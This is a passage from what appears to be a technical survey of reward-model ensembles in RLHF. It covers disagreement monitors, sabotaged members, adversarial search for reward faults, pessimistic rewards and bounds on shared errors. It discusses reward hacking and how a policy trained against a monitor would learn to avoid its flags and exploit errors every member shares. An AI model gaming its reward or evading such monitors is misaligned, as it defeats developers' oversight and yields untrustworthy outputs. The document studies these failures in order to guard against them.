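|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1.00 | 0.14 | −0.2 | +0.2 | no |
| B (one member overrates it) | −0.50 | 3.40 | −0.1 | +8.5 | yes |
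| C (three members overrate it) | 1.70 | 1.64 | −3.3 | +0.2 | yes |
| D (all members overrate it) | 2.00 | 0.14 | −0.2 | +0.2 | no |
| A2 (good, one member sabotaged) | 1.00 | 2.82 | −7.0 | +0.2 | yes |

The flag on C matters most, because C would otherwise beat A under the median. B already loses under the median, so its flag mainly warns about the member that scored it 8.0. The flag on A2 correctly points to the sabotaged member, even though nothing is wrong with the answer. If the same member causes most of the flags, the developer can retest or replace it. If the members that disagree change from one response to the next, over-optimisation is the more likely cause.

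The monitor needs a non-robust measure of spread. The median absolute deviation, which sets the scale for the Huber weights, is 0.1 for A, B, D and A2 and 0.2 for C, so a monitor using it would miss all three problems.

Xu, Lu and colleagues point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) that the members' prompt constants can also cause false alarms. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the constants. Each member scores D exactly one point above A, so the spread of these differences is zero. The spread of the differences between C and A is 1.65.

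If the system discards flagged responses automatically, the monitor becomes another pessimistic rule. The system would correctly choose A from A, B and C, but it would discard all three of A2, B and C, so one saboteur could again veto a good answer. A human reviewer could accept A2 and reject C, but reviews are expensive. Even with the independent 10% error rates assumed earlier, at least one member would dissent on 41% of responses. A developer would probably have to review only the responses that best-of-n selects, or a sample of the flagged ones.

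### How well disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement shows where a reward model needs more data. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, giving each member a new final layer and a random half of the data, which were human comparisons of summaries. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label only for the one on which the members disagreed most, until they had 4,096 labels. The reward models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons, and two other selection methods did no better.

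To find out why, they trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could measure an ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. If disagreement and error were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.36, a reviewer who checked the 10% of cases with the most disagreement would find about a quarter of the worst 10% of errors, while checking a random 10% would find a tenth of them. Such a monitor is still worth having if it takes little effort to run, but it would miss most of the serious errors.

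Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models instead. They also tested the ensemble only on ordinary summaries. Members may disagree more on outputs that a policy has found by optimising the reward.

In a small test, Afrin and Shihab used ensemble disagreement to choose training prompts. In each of three rounds, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference pairs from either high-disagreement prompts or random ones. Across three training seeds, the high-disagreement version scored 0.023 points higher on average with a separate evaluator, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive. The preference labels came from the ensemble's mean, so they could not correct an error that the members shared. Human labels for the same prompts might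 have helped more.

### Searching for disagreement on purpose

Disagreement is more useful when researchers deliberately look for responses that produce it. Bukharin and colleagues do this with a method called Adv-RM. They train an adversarial policy to maximise

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y),

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is another reward model and λ is between 8 and 12. The policy earns this reward only if R₁ scores the response above the starting policy's average for that prompt. They keep the responses with unusually high values, pair each one with an ordinary response marked as better, add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data and retrain the reward model from scratch.

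They attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators agreed that the response with the higher reward was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, respectively. The figures were 18% to 24% for responses from ordinary policies trained too long against the same reward models. The attacks exposed crude faults. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

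The large λ matters because two reward models can disagree about a response while both score it highly. In the synthetic experiments, 93% of the responses found with unequal weights met a strict test for being bad but highly scored, compared with 16% when the two models had equal weight. A monitor should therefore record how far the lowest scores fall below the median, as well as the overall spread.

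The correlation of −0.70 reported earlier may refer to this weighted difference instead of plain disagreement, because the paper uses one symbol for both.

Policies trained with the retrained reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many training steps as those trained with conventional ones. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss responses that every reward model overrates. The attacks also transferred only weakly between reward models, or not at all, so taking the median score of several different models might already have kept many of these faults from affecting the result. Removing the faults in advance is more valuable for a developer who can run only one reward model at deployment.

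### Warnings without an ensemble

A single reward model can also produce a warning, and a stronger judge can then take over the uncertain cases. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two responses and added an uncertainty measure based on its internal features φ:

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ).

The matrix Σ is small in directions that the training data cover well and larger elsewhere, so u rises for unfamiliar pairs. When u exceeded a threshold, the system sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs, on two tests of choosing the better response.

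| Test | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench without the judge, and 92.3% and 88.1% when the judge decided every pair. The uncertainty measure therefore flagged cases where a second opinion helped, but many errors remained among the pairs it did not flag.

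The benefit was smaller in policies trained on the combined signal. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, a policy trained with the judge deciding the most uncertain 18% of pairs had a win rate of 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when the judge decided random pairs and 28.1% without the judge. The results table has no error bars for these differences.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) build the caution into the reward model itself in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They repeatedly sample 64 responses, take the one the current reward model scores highest, and adjust the model's weights to lower that response's score relative to a typical response. A second term in the objective keeps the reward model consistent with the human preference data, so high scores remain mainly where those data support them.

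They tested this on summaries with 1-billion-parameter models, using a larger language model to compare the outputs with summaries written by people. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward won 40.8% of comparisons, compared with 7.2% for the original reward. But the original reward with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so on this task the main gain was removing the need for the penalty. In best-of-64, which has no KL penalty, the pessimistic reward raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

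Neither team compared its method with an ensemble. Like the prediction error that Yu and colleagues subtract, both methods could act on a response like D, but they could also count against a good but unusual answer.

### Checking for errors that every member shares

Finding a shared error requires an external check, because the members' scores alone can't reveal it. A developer who reviews only flagged responses will never review D, so they should also review a random sample of unflagged responses.

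A reviewer can find a common fault by reading a modest random sample of outputs. If a fault appears in 5% of a policy's outputs, a sample of 60 will include at least one example with 95% probability. If it appears in 1%, the sample needs to be about 300. Reinforcement learning tends to make a successful exploit frequent, and therefore easier to find this way. The reviewer must still recognise it as a fault, which is harder for a subtle factual error than for missing punctuation.

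Measuring how large the shared error is takes more care, because noise in a reference evaluator looks like shared error. Let z be the error in the ensemble's mean, apart from any constant for the prompt, and let η₁ be the reference's own error. If the two are independent, the measured variance is Var(z) + Var(η₁), which is too high. Afrin and Shihab remove the excess by adding another reference with error η₂ and computing the covariance of the two measured errors, z − η₁ and z − η₂:

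Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z) − Cov(z, η₁) − Cov(z, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

The last three terms are zero if the references' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single reference with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two references gave 0.623.

This condition is hard to meet. If the two references share an error with a variance of 0.5 that the ensemble lacks, the estimate is 0.5 too high. If both references overrate padded answers as much as the ensemble does, the padding error cancels out of both measurements and the estimate leaves it out. The studies of correlated judges show that using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different mechanisms, such as an exact test of the answer and a learned evaluator.

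In their comparison with real models, using the ensemble to choose among responses to open-ended prompts lowered quality by 4.0 points according to one learned reference and 7.3 according to another. They have therefore confirmed the correction only on simulated data.

The same estimate is the basis of their bound for rules fixed in advance, which they tested on grade-school mathematics with an exact check of the answer as one reference. For m pairs of responses with all scores between 0 and 1, the upper limit on the error variance is

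v̂ + 4 · √(log(1/δ) / (2m)),

where v̂ is the estimate and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. With m = 80 and δ = 0.025, the added margin is about 0.61. The median estimate was only 0.017, so uncertainty about the variance swamped the variance itself, which explains why the bound proved too loose to be useful. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

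An automatic answer checker could process 100,000 comparisons, but that is too many for tasks that need human judgement. At five minutes per comparison, the figure Gleave and Irving assume, they would take one person about four years of full-time work. Finding a common fault by random review takes much less work than establishing a guarantee about all errors.

### When the policy is trained against the monitor

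*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats the policy in reward training as an adaptive adversary. If disagreement flags affect the reward, the policy will learn to avoid them too. None of the experiments described here trained a policy against a separate disagreement monitor, but the rules show what the policy would gain by avoiding its flags.

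The best argument for letting a robust rule set the reward and recording disagreement separately is that training then gives the policy no direct incentive to remove the warning. Raising the two lowest scores of a response like C does not increase its median score, but it does increase its minimum. Training on the minimum therefore moves the policy towards responses that all members rate highly, whether these are good or, like D, exploit a shared error.

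Suppose the developer instead gives every flagged response a very low reward. With a threshold of 0.5, the median can then exceed the average of the two lowest scores by at most 1.02 points before the response is flagged, because the standard deviation is 0.49g when three members score a response g points above the other two. The policy can still exploit a three-member error of about one point, and the penalty doesn't limit errors that all five members share. Training against the monitor would therefore reduce exploits like C and leave D as the most rewarding target.

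Even if the flags never enter the reward, a developer who tries several training runs and keeps the one with the fewest flags is selecting for agreement, though much less strongly than reinforcement learning would. Low disagreement is also hard to interpret. In Coste and colleagues' runs, the members' variance grew far less when the reward included a penalty for it, but that measurement alone can't show whether the policy made fewer errors or moved towards errors the members share. Random external checks help because the policy can't avoid them by making the members agree.

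### Refreshing the reward models during training

A developer can also update the reward models as the policy changes, by sampling the policy's current outputs, getting new labels for them and retraining the members. If people recognise that padded answers are no better, their labels can correct a preference for padding that every member had. The new labels must come from outside the ensemble, and the sample must include unflagged outputs, or the update will correct errors like C and leave errors like D in place.

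The two rounds of retraining by Bukharin and colleagues come closest to this, although their examples came from an adversarial policy and were labeled automatically. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

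A failed attack doesn't prove a reward model is safe. Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against others, and that weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Their attacks tried up to 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps. Combining several kinds of adversarial training gave broader protection, and they report that the resulting reward models reduced reward hacking.

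Refreshing the members also makes old measurements unreliable. New members have new scales and prompt constants, so the developer must reset the threshold for flags and use fresh data to re-estimate error correlations and any variance. Afrin and Shihab's limits on search extend to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if, given the search's history so far, the errors still average zero and keep the same bound on their tails. They warn that training a policy can break this condition, and their guarantee doesn't cover a policy and reward models that change in response to each other.
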